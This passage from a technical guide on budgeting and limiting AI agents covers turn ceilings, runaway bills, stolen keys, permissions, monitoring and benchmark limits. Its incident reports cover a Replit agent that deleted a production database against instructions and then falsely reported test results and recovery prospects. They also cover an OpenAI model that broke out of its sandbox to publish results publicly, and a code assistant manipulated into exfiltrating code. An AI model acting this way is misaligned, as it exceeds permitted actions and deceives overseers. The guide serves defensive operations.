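3. Save the state. This includes the conversation, the files, the identifiers needed to resume and a list of the actions taken. Genkit's *Agent error handling* describes one approach, in which this development kit keeps a snapshot of the turns that finished before a run stopped. A snapshot of the conversation doesn't restore outside systems, which may have changed by the time the run resumes.

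4. Report what the agent did, what it did not do and what remains uncertain. The harness should take the completed actions from tool results or the database, because the agent's own summary can be wrong. It should also mark the run as incomplete in a separate field, so that other software doesn't have to interpret the text.

5. Resume the run, extend it or hand it over. More turns make sense if the agent was still making progress, for example if the number of failing tests was falling. If the agent lacks information or permission, a person should take over.

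To set up the reserve in Anthropic's kit, an operator can give the run a lower turn limit and, if the run reaches it, resume the session for a few more turns with instructions to report. If the limit is a money budget, the harness has to request the summary before the conversation has spent it all, because the kit rejects the request after that. With a $5 budget, the harness could request the summary at $4.50.

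### A support agent with one refund left

Suppose a shop's support agent has a limit of 40 turns, with the last three reserved. A customer has returned $80 headphones and a $25 charger, and asks for both refunds. On turn 35 the agent refunds the headphones, and the payment system returns a reference number. On turns 36 and 37 it searches for proof that the charger arrived but finds none.

The harness now blocks the refund tool and tells the agent to wrap up:

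- On turn 38, the agent looks up both orders in the payment system, which shows a refund of $80 and none for the charger.
- On turn 39, it saves a note in the customer's file. The note lists the completed refund with its reference number, the missing one and the reason for the delay.
- On turn 40, it tells the customer that the $80 is on its way, that it has not refunded the $25, and that an employee will check whether the charger arrived.

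The harness marks the run as incomplete and sends the case to an employee, who can start with the missing return record instead of reading 40 turns of conversation. Another 40 turns would probably not have helped, because the agent couldn't check whether the parcel was in the warehouse.

Without the reserve, the agent might have spent turns 38 to 40 on more searches and ended without a message. The customer would probably have written again to ask for both refunds, and a new run without the history could have paid the $80 twice. Reversing the first refund to make the result consistent would also have been wrong, because the customer was entitled to it.

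If the agent requests the second refund on turn 37 and the payment system doesn't respond, the note should list that refund as uncertain rather than as not done. Whoever continues should check the payment system before trying again. Retrying is safer if the harness attaches the same identifier to every attempt at that refund and the payment system uses it to reject duplicates.

### Keeping a ceiling across resumptions

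If software automatically resumes every run that reaches its limit, the limit no longer bounds the total work and only interrupts it. For example, an agent limited to 40 turns can run for 400 if a scheduler restarts it nine times.

Resuming also costs more than starting a separate run of the same length, because the agent keeps its earlier history. In the earlier cost example without caching, 40 turns cost $4.89, so four separate runs would cost $19.56, while one run that resumes three times and reaches 160 turns costs $62.76. With perfect caching, the four separate runs cost about $3.34 and the resumed run about $7.60, but the cached history may expire before the run resumes. Compacting the history would lower the cost but could lose details such as which refund the agent has already made.

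Resuming a run often resets a counter unintentionally. A plain message such as "Continue" restarts the turn count in some kits and starts a new task budget for a Claude model. But Anthropic notes that the new countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the context, so the agent may have less room than the operator expects.

The operator therefore needs a total limit for the task, stored outside the agent. Before each run, the software subtracts what earlier runs have used from that total, then limits the run to the amount left or the normal limit for one run, whichever is smaller. If the limits are 40 turns per run and 60 per task, a first run that uses all 40 leaves 20 for a resumption, including the turns reserved for its ending. Once the total is used up, the software refuses to start another run. The same calculation works for money. A separate cap on the number of resumptions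 stops runs that fail immediately from restarting indefinitely.

This total should apply to the task rather than the session, because Anthropic's kit can also copy a session into a new branch to try another approach. If each branch received its own 60 turns, the task could exceed its limit through branching, just as it can through resuming. The total should include retries, branches and subagents. If two runs can start at the same time, the software should deduct each run's allowance before it starts and return any unused turns afterwards. Otherwise, both runs could use the same remaining turns.

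Anthropic also offers a cap of this kind for sessions on its Managed Agents service. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains that the platform adds up the token cost of every thread in a session and pauses the session when the total reaches the budget. The operator can then raise, lower or remove the cap. The cap applies across pauses within one session, but the operator still has to add up the costs of separate sessions for the same task.

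If software raises the cap at every pause, the cap no longer limits the run, much as automatic credit top-ups can cancel a limit on an account. One small automatic extension, like the one Gao and Peng tested, is reasonable as long as it fits within the task's total. Raising the total should require a person who has seen the report on the unfinished run and can explain why more turns would help.

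## Preventing runaway spending and unwanted actions

A total limit for each task stops one job from restarting forever. It also works well against a ruinous bill but poorly against an agent that does something harmful, though operators often expect it to protect them from both of these larger dangers. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, lists the two dangers separately in its 2026 ranking for applications built on language models. Unbounded consumption, which means using resources without proper controls, rose from tenth place to sixth, according to the news site SC Media. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) reports that excessive agency, which means that an application can do more than its job requires, is in third place.

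### Two large bills without an attacker

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. An accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

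*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail. The agent was looking for errors in a financial company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. A formatting tool failed on that record, and the agent kept trying to correct it. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases. Churchill, who runs a consultancy, attributes these details to Mandiant's report, but Help Net Security's article doesn't include them, so they are less certain than the figures.

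The agent made at least four calls a second, at roughly $3.33 each. An agent that waits for each response before sending its next request can hardly work that fast, so it probably made many calls in parallel or through subagents. A turn limit could have counted dozens of those calls as one turn. The price is also high for a model call, since $3.33 pays for more than a million input tokens at the $3 per million in the earlier example. The agent may therefore have been calling some other paid service. If so, a budget that counted only token costs would have missed most of the bill.

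The safest control here is a cap on calls to the expensive service, which the harness checks before each call. A cap of 50 would have kept the charges to about $167. A stall detector might have stopped the loop earlier, especially if it compared errors. Neither would have fully protected the business transactions, because a few wrong entries in a billing database can disrupt them.

*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller and slower case. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project. While he travelled, the agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer he wasn't checking. He found that OpenAI was charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He paid just under $500 and got no refund.

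Codex itself told Albergotti that the agent had looped because it took its prompt "too literally". That is weak evidence about the cause, but the billing is easier to understand. Prepaid credit normally sets a hard cap, because the agent stops when the credit runs out. Automatic top-ups remove that cap, and each five-dollar charge looks too small to worry about. Albergotti had never limited the top-ups, so nearly a hundred went through. A maximum of ten per month would have ended the loop at $50.

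A turn limit would have helped only if the whole loop was one run. A cap on top-ups works either way, and the user doesn't need to understand how the agent counts turns.

### How a poisoned source multiplies tool calls

An attacker can also cause a runaway bill without breaking into anything. The security company Forcepoint simulated one such method, agent-tool fan-out, from OWASP's 2026 list. The attacker publishes a page or runs a data source that answers each request with a long list of "related topics". A research agent told to investigate related items looks up every topic, and each lookup returns another list.

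The growth depends on how many new topics each call returns. If every call returns k topics and the agent follows all of them, the number of calls after n levels is:

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

With five topics per call, the agent makes 31 calls by the second level and 781 by the fourth. With ten, it makes 111 and 11,111. A limit on depth, meaning how many levels the agent may follow, helps a lot when the lists are short. It helps less when they are long, since 100 topics per call produce 10,101 calls in two levels, so the operator also needs a cap on total calls.

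In Forcepoint's simulation, an agent without such limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, which ends the run when it detects too many follow-up tasks. That agent made one call, at a cost of two cents.

The ratio of 500 to one depends on settings that Forcepoint chose. Jyotika Singh, the researcher who wrote up the simulation, told SC Media that the company had assumed a price of two cents per call and a stopping point of 500 calls. With a stopping point of 1,000, the ratio would have been 1,000 to one. The poisoned source was a simulated lookup tool rather than a real website, and Forcepoint has not seen this attack in the real world. The simulation shows how the attack works, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens or what it would cost.

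The protected agent also probably didn't get much research done with a single call. If one poisoned page can end a run, an attacker can still block the work, even without being able to inflate the bill. A better harness would discard the suspicious source, let the agent continue with others, and end the run only at the total cap. A repeated-call check wouldn't help much, because every topic is new.

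The fixed price of two cents also leaves out the cost of the growing history. OWASP's entry, as quoted by SC Media, puts the cost of a turn at about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. The second figure is close to the 48 cents in the earlier cost example without caching. The first is too low for most agents, since at the same prices it would pay for only about 330 input tokens, and all the tool definitions would have to fit within them. If the cost rises evenly between the two figures, 100 turns cost about $25. Good caching would greatly reduce that total.

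OWASP's main point is that rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, do not catch such a session because no single request in it looks unusual. *API Cost Protection*, a guide by Zuplo, which sells such controls, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests per minute. Software that makes 99 requests per minute never reaches that limit but makes 142,560 requests in a day. At Forcepoint's figure of two cents per request, that comes to about $2,850. A rate limit still gives people time to react, but it needs to be combined with a cap on the total.

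Singh also describes an attack that fits into a single turn. The attacker adds to an ordinary question a sentence that makes the model reason at great length before it answers. A turn limit does not prevent this, and a money budget takes effect only after the response has arrived, so the operator has to limit the tokens in each response.

### Stolen keys

All limits in the harness apply only to requests that pass through it. A thief who copies the operator's API key, the secret code that tells a vendor which account to charge, can use it with other software, without the harness's turn limits, budgets or stall detectors.

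Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one thief used stolen keys to supply a service that resells access to AI models. The thief made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. At that rate, about $2,000 per minute, the thief would have reached a vendor-enforced cap of $1,000 on the key in about 30 seconds.

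The loss can also build up slowly. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attack on METR, an AI research organisation. The attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent, got the agent to reveal its key, and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated the value of the stolen usage at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. A cap on the key would have reduced the loss, but the agent should not have been able to read the key at all. The harness sends the requests to the vendor, so it can keep the key where the model cannot access it.

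An operator with small, steady bills can set a low cap. Zuplo cites a report by the technology site The Register about a startup with three developers that usually spent $180 a month. A thief used its API key to run up $82,314 in 48 hours. A monthly cap of $500, almost three times the startup's usual spending, would have taken effect in less than 20 minutes at that average rate.

A spending cap on a key has a drawback, because a thief who uses up the allowance also locks out the operator's agents. Giving each agent its own key limits the interruption to one agent. It also lets the operator see which agent ran up the charges and revoke that agent's key without stopping the others.

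### Which control would have stopped each case

| Control | Accounting agent | Codex loop | Poisoned source | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the run | Yes, if it counts the paid calls | Yes, if the loop was one run | Yes, but one turn can contain many calls | No |
| Cap on one tool | Yes | Possibly, if the agent reread the data with one tool | Yes | No |
| Repeated-call check | Probably, if it also compares errors | Probably | No, because every topic is new | No |
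| Spending cap across runs | Yes, if it includes the paid service | Yes | Yes, but later than a ceiling on the run | No, if only the harness enforces it |
| Cap on the key or account | Yes, if it takes effect without delay | Yes, including a cap on top-ups | Yes, but late | Yes |
| Alert only | Too slow | Yes, if the user reads it and acts | Too slow for a fast agent | Only if someone quickly revokes the key |

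A spending cap on the key or account covers the most cases but is the crudest control. It has to be high enough for all normal work, so a single faulty run can waste a lot of money before reaching it. Every agent under the cap then stops. Operators should use it as a backstop and rely on tighter limits for individual runs and tools.

Not every spending cap stops an agent from spending. Zuplo distinguishes hard caps, which block further requests, from soft caps, which let them through and charge for the excess later. A soft cap therefore works only as an alert. Even a hard cap can fail if it depends on billing data that arrives late. The accounting agent ran for less than an hour, so a cap that used hourly billing data might not have stopped it.

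### When an alert is enough

The amount an agent spends after an alert is its rate of spending multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. The accounting agent spent at least $830 a minute, so it would have spent at least $16,600 if somebody had taken 20 minutes to respond. Albergotti's agent spent a little over $100 on its most expensive days. An alert at $50 would have given him days to prevent most of the bill, if he had seen it while travelling.

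An operator can use the same calculation in advance. If staff take two hours to respond to an alert and the acceptable loss is $200, an alert is enough only for agents that can't spend more than $100 an hour. Agents that can spend faster need a limit that takes effect automatically.

Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that only 32% of surveyed organisations said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% said they needed hours and manual steps. Cequence sells software that controls agents, so it benefits from such results. The figures are also self-reported, but companies have little reason to make themselves look slower than they are.

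Alerts can also fail because the response is slow. The backup company Cohesity notes that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was monitoring its systems when an AI agent attacked them. The agent still completed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days before the response caught up. That is only about 160 actions an hour, so the response was slow even by human standards.

An attacker can also stay below the threshold. Help Net Security reports that one group collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. An operator should also name one person who receives the alerts and has the authority to stop the agent. Singh points out that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance departments rarely review how agents work.

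### A ceiling limits the chances, not the damage

A limit on calls also limits spending, which adds up over many calls, but a single harmful action can be enough to cause damage. In July 2025, according to the security company WitnessAI, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live production database with one command. Even a limit of one tool call would have allowed this. The agent acted during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and despite explicit instructions not to change anything. It then invented test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

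What a ceiling does limit is the number of chances for something to go wrong. Let q be the probability of a harmful action on each turn and T the number of turns. If the turns are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

If q, the chance of a harmful action on each turn, is 0.1%, a run of 50 turns has a 4.9% chance of at least one harmful action, and a run of 500 turns has a 39% chance. Shortening the run from 500 turns to 50 removes most of the risk but rules out any task that needs more than 50 turns. Keeping the risk below 1% would require a limit of 10 turns.

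The operator can get the same benefit by making each turn safer. If better permissions reduce q from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance over 500 turns falls to 4.9%, the same as for 50 turns at the old rate. The agent can still do long tasks.

Neither calculation includes the size of the damage, so the ceiling is the same for an agent that can at worst pay a wrong refund of $100 and one that can destroy a database worth a million dollars. With a 4.9% chance of a harmful action, the expected loss per run is about $5 for the first agent and about $49,000 for the second.

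### Why the turns are not independent

The formula assumes that the risk is the same on every turn, whatever happened before. In practice, the risk may depend mainly on the task. Suppose 1% of tasks have a 10% chance of a harmful action on every turn, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, and all other tasks are safe. The average chance on the first turn is still 0.1%. But by turn 50, nearly all the dangerous tasks have gone wrong, so the agent has caused harm in just under 1% of runs. Lowering the limit from 500 turns to 50 would therefore barely reduce the risk. To halve it, the operator would need a limit of about six turns.

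The risk can also grow during a run. Suppose it is 0.004% on the first turn and rises by 0.004 percentage points each turn. After 50 turns, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 5%, almost the same as in the independent case. After 500 turns, it is over 99% instead of 39%. A ceiling on turns is therefore much more valuable for an agent whose risk grows this way.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives some reason to expect growing risk. It describes the company's internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. In one test, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran. It then published its results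 on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in an internal chat.

A shorter time limit might have prevented that publication. The agent met an obstacle and tried repeatedly to get past it, and each failure made another attempt more likely, so a flat risk of 0.1% per turn would describe the run badly. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. If an agent forgets a prohibition after 200 turns, its early turns are a poor guide to the risk of the later ones.

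One harmful action can also lead to others, as when the Replit agent deleted a database and then gave a false account of it. An operator should therefore measure how the risk varies by turn instead of assuming it is constant. Serious harm is usually too rare to measure this way, but blocked actions are more common. If the harness records the turn number each time it denies a forbidden action, the operator can see whether such attempts become more frequent in long runs or come mostly from a few kinds of task.

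### Permissions and approval

Permissions limit what an agent can do on any turn. The accounting agent needed to read the ledger and perhaps suggest corrections, but according to Churchill it could also change the billing databases directly. If it had had read-only access and a separate place for its suggestions, the loop would still have cost money, but the agent couldn't have entered anything in the live records. The Replit agent could have worked on a copy of the database, without a password for the real one.

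Some agents need a dangerous permission to do their jobs. A refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so the operator should limit the amount as well as the number. A cap of three refunds would still allow three refunds of $10,000 each. A better rule might allow up to $100 per refund and $300 per customer, and require approval for anything larger. The payment system is the best place to enforce this rule, because the rule then applies even if the agent finds another way to call that system.

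Approval suits actions that are irreversible, expensive or rare, such as deleting data or sending a contract. It works badly for routine actions, partly because of the workload. If 1,000 runs a day each ask for three approvals and a careful decision takes 30 seconds, reviewing them takes 25 hours of work a day. Reviewers will either fall behind or approve requests without reading them.

The harness should require human approval for certain tools and amounts, regardless of the model's assessment of the particular case. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, which calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk". One reason is that the system under review often decides when to ask a person, so a mistaken or manipulated model can fail to ask.

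In the Cequence survey, only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action. Most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions granted at the start. An agent given access for one project can then still use it months later for something else.

### Monitoring the sequence of actions

Permissions and approvals apply to one action at a time, but a series of permitted actions can have a result the operator would never have approved. Mandiant's testers showed this with an internal assistant that managed a company's code, Help Net Security reports. They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it access to their own account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The assistant copied confidential code and uploaded it to that account. Neither step broke a rule, because the assistant had permission to read the code and GitHub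 was on the company's list of approved sites.

The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends monitoring for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as an agent reading a database and then immediately calling an outside service. Such a rule needs more detail to be useful, because a support agent does this when it looks up an order and then contacts the payment company. The rule should also account for which data the agent read, where it sent them, and whether the task required sending them. For the code assistant, approving a list of GitHub accounts would have been safer than approving the whole site.

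After its own incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a broader monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is safer than only sending a message, because the agent can't carry on while the user is away.

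To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the missed ones were of low severity. It gives no detection rate and acknowledges that the model didn't always misbehave in the same way in the replays. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end. It did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI judged this incident minor, but an operator with important software running on the same machine might disagree.

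OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a short period of limited use by the company's own employees. The first version of the monitor also interrupted people more often than necessary, and OpenAI was still adjusting it. An operator who copies this approach should count false alarms as well as detections, because users who see many false alarms will start to dismiss real alarms.

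Sequence monitoring and ceilings can support each other. After several denied actions, a harness could reduce an agent's remaining turns or remove its access to outside services until a person reviews the run. This restricts an agent when there is evidence that it is trying to get around a rule, while letting other agents continue with long tasks.

### Limits for a fleet of agents

A limit on each run doesn't cap total spending if nothing limits the number of runs. If a company has 200 agents that each start a run every hour, with a $5 budget per run, it can spend $24,000 a day without any run exceeding its budget. OWASP describes the same problem, in which sessions each stay within their budget but together cost hundreds of dollars.

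Harmful actions add up in the same way. If each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a harmful action, 1,000 runs of 50 turns produce an average of 50 harmful actions. Cutting the limit to 25 turns halves that number only if the agents do less work. If the operator splits the same work into 2,000 shorter runs, the total number of turns and the expected number of harmful actions stay the same.

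The operator therefore needs limits at several levels. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* summarises Forcepoint's advice to set budgets for individual keys, users and teams. The company with 200 agents might set limits of $5 per run, $30 per agent per day and $2,000 per day for the whole fleet. An agent could use its full daily budget in six runs, but all 200 could not do so on the same day, because that would cost $6,000. The fleet limit saves money only if agents rarely need their full budgets on the same day, so the operator should set it from records of total daily spending.

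Limits on actions need a shared count as well. If each of 200 agents may pay three refunds a day of up to $100 each, together they can pay $60,000 a day. The payment system can enforce a total of, say, $5,000 a day across all agents. The harness for a single agent can't do this because it has no record of other agents' refunds.

Agents in a fleet also tend to fail together. If they all use the same model and tools, one broken tool or corrupted file can send many of them into the same loop within minutes. A harness that monitors each run separately cannot distinguish this from a difficult task, so the fleet should have its own stopping rule. If 2% of runs normally reach their limit and the share suddenly rises to 20%, the software can stop launching new runs until someone finds the cause.

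These controls depend on knowing which agents exist. According to Mondaq, Microsoft warns in its report that agents are multiplying faster than organisations can track them. Many keep access they no longer need, and nobody is clearly responsible for them. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity and recording who created it, what it is for and who is responsible for it.

Forgotten agents are a particular problem because their keys may still work. In the Cequence survey, organisations had paused, cancelled or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those had real access that nobody removed. A fleet budget in the harness does not cover an old agent that runs outside the harness, but a cap on the vendor account does if the agent charges that account. An expiry date on every key would stop such an agent even if nobody remembers it.

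## How limits affect published test results

Operators often choose an agent partly on its published test scores. Whoever ran the test also had to set a limit, and the same agent can score higher if it gets more turns or more money. To interpret a score, a reader therefore needs to know:

- the limits on turns, tokens, money and time, and which of them actually ended runs
- how many attempts the agent had at each task, and whether the score reflects the average attempt or the best one
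- how the tester scored runs that reached a limit

The way a tester scores cut-off runs can alone change a result a lot. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks, solves 60 and gives a wrong answer to 15. The limit cuts off the other 25, although the work in 10 of these is already correct. If the tester counts cut-off runs as failures, the score is 60%. If the tester scores whatever work exists at the cut-off, it is 70%. If the tester leaves the cut-off runs out, it is 60 out of 75, or 80%. Leaving them out is the hardest choice to defend, because long runs tend to come from harder or vaguer tasks. Counting them all as failures can be too harsh, since nearly all the Kimi K3 runs that Smékal repeated with a higher limit completed.

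### What three tests disclose

Most of this information comes from three recent tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open mathematical problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. In *CodeClash*, Yang and colleagues had agents improve programs that then competed in games. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* compared agents that write programs for simulated robots.

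| Test | Limits on one run | Attempts | What usually ended a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom | $300 and 72 hours | One per problem | The money limit |
| Programming tournaments, Yang and colleagues | 30 turns and $1 per round | Ten tournaments of 15 rounds for each pair of models in each game | The model's own decision, or the turn limit for some models |
| Robot programs, *A Controlled Study* | Two hours, plus 80 turns in Claude Code but no turn limit in Codex | Five per task | The model's own decision |

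The tests also differ in how they treat unfinished work. Adamczewski and Bloom count an attempt as unsolved if it reaches a limit without a verified proof. In *CodeClash*, the game uses whatever code exists when the agent reaches its editing limit. The agents know this, and the instructions warn them against reaching the limit partway through a change to the game logic, because a program that doesn't run can lose the round.

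### Two solved problems, or five, or seventeen

In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, an agent has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra spent about $15 an hour, so it would use up $300 in about 20 hours, well before the 72-hour limit.

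Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent configurations. These brought the number of solved problems to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the five are not a benchmark score, because the budgets, configurations and number of attempts varied. The benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 problems as solved by 29 October, including solutions by anybody, with or without AI.

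The same 68 problems can therefore accurately be described as 3%, 7% or 25% solved, but only the 3% figure is suitable for comparing models. The further attempts are still useful for estimating costs. Astra's 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, and about 98% of the money went on failed attempts. Including failed attempts, the cost was about $16,000 per solution but $44,000 per solved problem, because ten of the 14 solutions were for the same two problems.

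Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, and problem 126 in all four, at $154 to $249 each. The table shows how many of these solutions would have fit within a smaller budget, which indicates the probable effect of a lower limit.

| Budget per attempt | Problem 74 | Problem 126 | Expected number solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.3 |
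| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2.0 |

With a limit of $100 per problem, Astra would have had about a two-in-three chance of scoring zero like the other four models. Readers would then have had no sign that it was better at these problems. This estimate is rough because the attempts did not all use the same configuration, and an agent that knows it has only $100 may work differently.

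The budget also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can take more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI cites another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that wasn't in the Lean library. An agent could find a correct argument, run out of money while translating it into Lean, and get the same score as an agent that found nothing.

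### A budget nearly twice as large as intended

Astra's result also needed a correction. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so their harness used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts recorded as reaching the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and removed one solution, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405, which lowered Astra's score from three out of 68 to two.

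Adamczewski and Bloom argue that an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300. That is true when the agent doesn't know its limit, but this agent had a tool that displayed its remaining budget. When it had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. With the correct figure, it might have hurried to finish another proof, or given up on one it solved. They acknowledge that the agent might have behaved differently, but they chose to keep the run rather than discard it. That seems reasonable because the other models scored zero, but in a close comparison it would be safer to repeat the run.

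Some cost figures may not have been corrected. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at up to $300 each. But the 65 attempts that reached the faulty limit would alone have cost about $35,000 to $37,000, at $545 to $572 each.

### Equal budgets can buy unequal amounts of work

Epoch AI limits a related test, its Open Problems benchmark, by output tokens. Models get one million output tokens per run and four runs per problem, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). This limit can't be converted into dollars without knowing how much input the agent reads. At the list price of $50 per million output tokens that the robotics study gives for GPT-6 Astra, the output of a run that reached the limit would cost $50. The input could cost less than that or several times as much, depending on how often the agent sends its history.

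The unit used to set a limit can favour one model over another. In the robotics study's price list, GPT-6 Sol costs exactly a fifth as much as Astra for input, cached input and output. Sol can therefore process five times as many tokens under a money limit, whereas a token limit allows both models the same number but makes Astra's run cost five times as much. Tests with a money limit are more useful to an operator who wants the most work for a fixed price. Tests with a token limit better show how well a model uses a given amount of text.

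Scores under a money limit also go out of date when prices change. The robotics study records that the list prices for DeepSeek V4 fell by 43% between 24 and 26 September 2026. A $300 budget then bought 75% more tokens, so the same model could have scored higher without any technical improvement. Testers should therefore report the prices and the date along with the budget.

### One attempt or several

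More attempts raise the chance of solving a task at least once, just as more turns raise the chance of at least one harmful action. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If its true chance is one in three and the attempts are independent, it will pass a test with one attempt 33% of the time and a test that accepts any success in four attempts 80% of the time. The second test can also cost four times as much.

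The figure that matters to an operator depends on whether there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Software can check a Lean proof, so a mathematician can run four attempts and keep one that passes. A customer service agent usually gets one chance to issue the right refund, so its operator should look at the average success rate of a single attempt.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. When Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, they excluded any that an infrastructure failure ended before a verdict. This is fair if the failures are unrelated to the agent. If long runs crash more often, excluding the crashed runs makes the agent look better than an operator would find it.

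### Unequal limits within one comparison

The robotics study ran eight of its ten agent settings in Claude Code, with a limit of 80 turns, and the two GPT-6 settings in Codex, without a turn limit. The limit probably put the agents in Claude Code at little disadvantage, because their median sessions ended well below it, though medians don't show how many of the longest sessions reached 80 turns. The median session lasted under 12 minutes for every setting except DeepSeek V4, which took 29 minutes, so typical sessions also ended well before the two-hour limit.

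Any runs cut off by the turn limit would most likely have lowered the scores in Claude Code. After two rounds of feedback, the three Opus 5 settings in Claude Code succeeded with 74 to 81% of objects, while the GPT-6 settings in Codex reached 48 and 53%. The limit therefore can't explain why the GPT-6 settings did worse than the Opus 5 settings. It could slightly affect the comparison with weaker models in Claude Code, such as DeepSeek V4, which scored 44% and took the most turns.

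The models also had different limits that a comparison of turn limits alone would miss. The Claude models had a context window of one million tokens, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 had a window of 200,000 tokens and a smaller maximum length for each response. Compaction starts sooner with a smaller window.

Changing a limit may also have no effect on how an agent behaves. The researchers gave one Opus 5 setting a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens per request and another a budget of 4,000. The median amount of reasoning in the session that wrote the first program was almost the same, at 17,800 and 18,600 tokens, because the model typically used only about 400 tokens per turn, far below either budget. The researchers therefore treat these settings as repeated samples of one model instead of a test of reasoning effort. The initial scores were 41% with the larger budget and 57% with the smaller,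 which gives an idea of how much results can vary by chance.

The finished robot programs had their own limit on control steps. After two rounds of feedback, 14% of the failures came from programs that reached it, up from 8% at the start. Some of these programs might have succeeded with more steps, while others were probably stuck.

*CodeClash* gave all models the same limits of 30 turns and $1, but the turn limit affected some models more than others. Yang and colleagues found that the cost limit never ended a round, while some models often used all their turns. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder usually took 22 to 27 turns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini rarely took more than 15. A higher cost limit would therefore have changed nothing, but a turn limit of 15 would have cut off mainly the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder.

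A lower turn limit could have changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an Elo rating of 1,389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1,360. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 29-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 54% of matches. Claude usually took more turns than GPT-5, so a lower limit would have hurt it more. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between how many turns a model used and how well it did, and Qwen3-Coder came last despite using most of its turns.

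### When a simulated user ends the session

Tests can also end for reasons other than a fixed limit. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested programming assistants with a language model that played the user. This simulated user has a confidence score that changes every round, and the session ends if the score falls to zero, as if the user had switched to another product.

Letting the user end the session is closer to real use than a fixed limit, but it makes session length harder to interpret. A session of ten messages may mean that the assistant finished quickly or that the user gave up. Deng and colleagues report the number of messages and the estimated cost alongside the test results, which helps distinguish the two. They also run tests when the user believes a stage is complete and again at the end of the session, so readers can see whether the assistant fixed earlier mistakes.

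A programming score depends partly on the kind of user being simulated. On average, the assistants passed more than 75% of the tests for requested features when the simulated user was a software architect, but fewer than 25% when it was a non-programmer. If the non-programmers lost confidence sooner, shorter sessions could explain part of that gap.

### Guidance for evaluators

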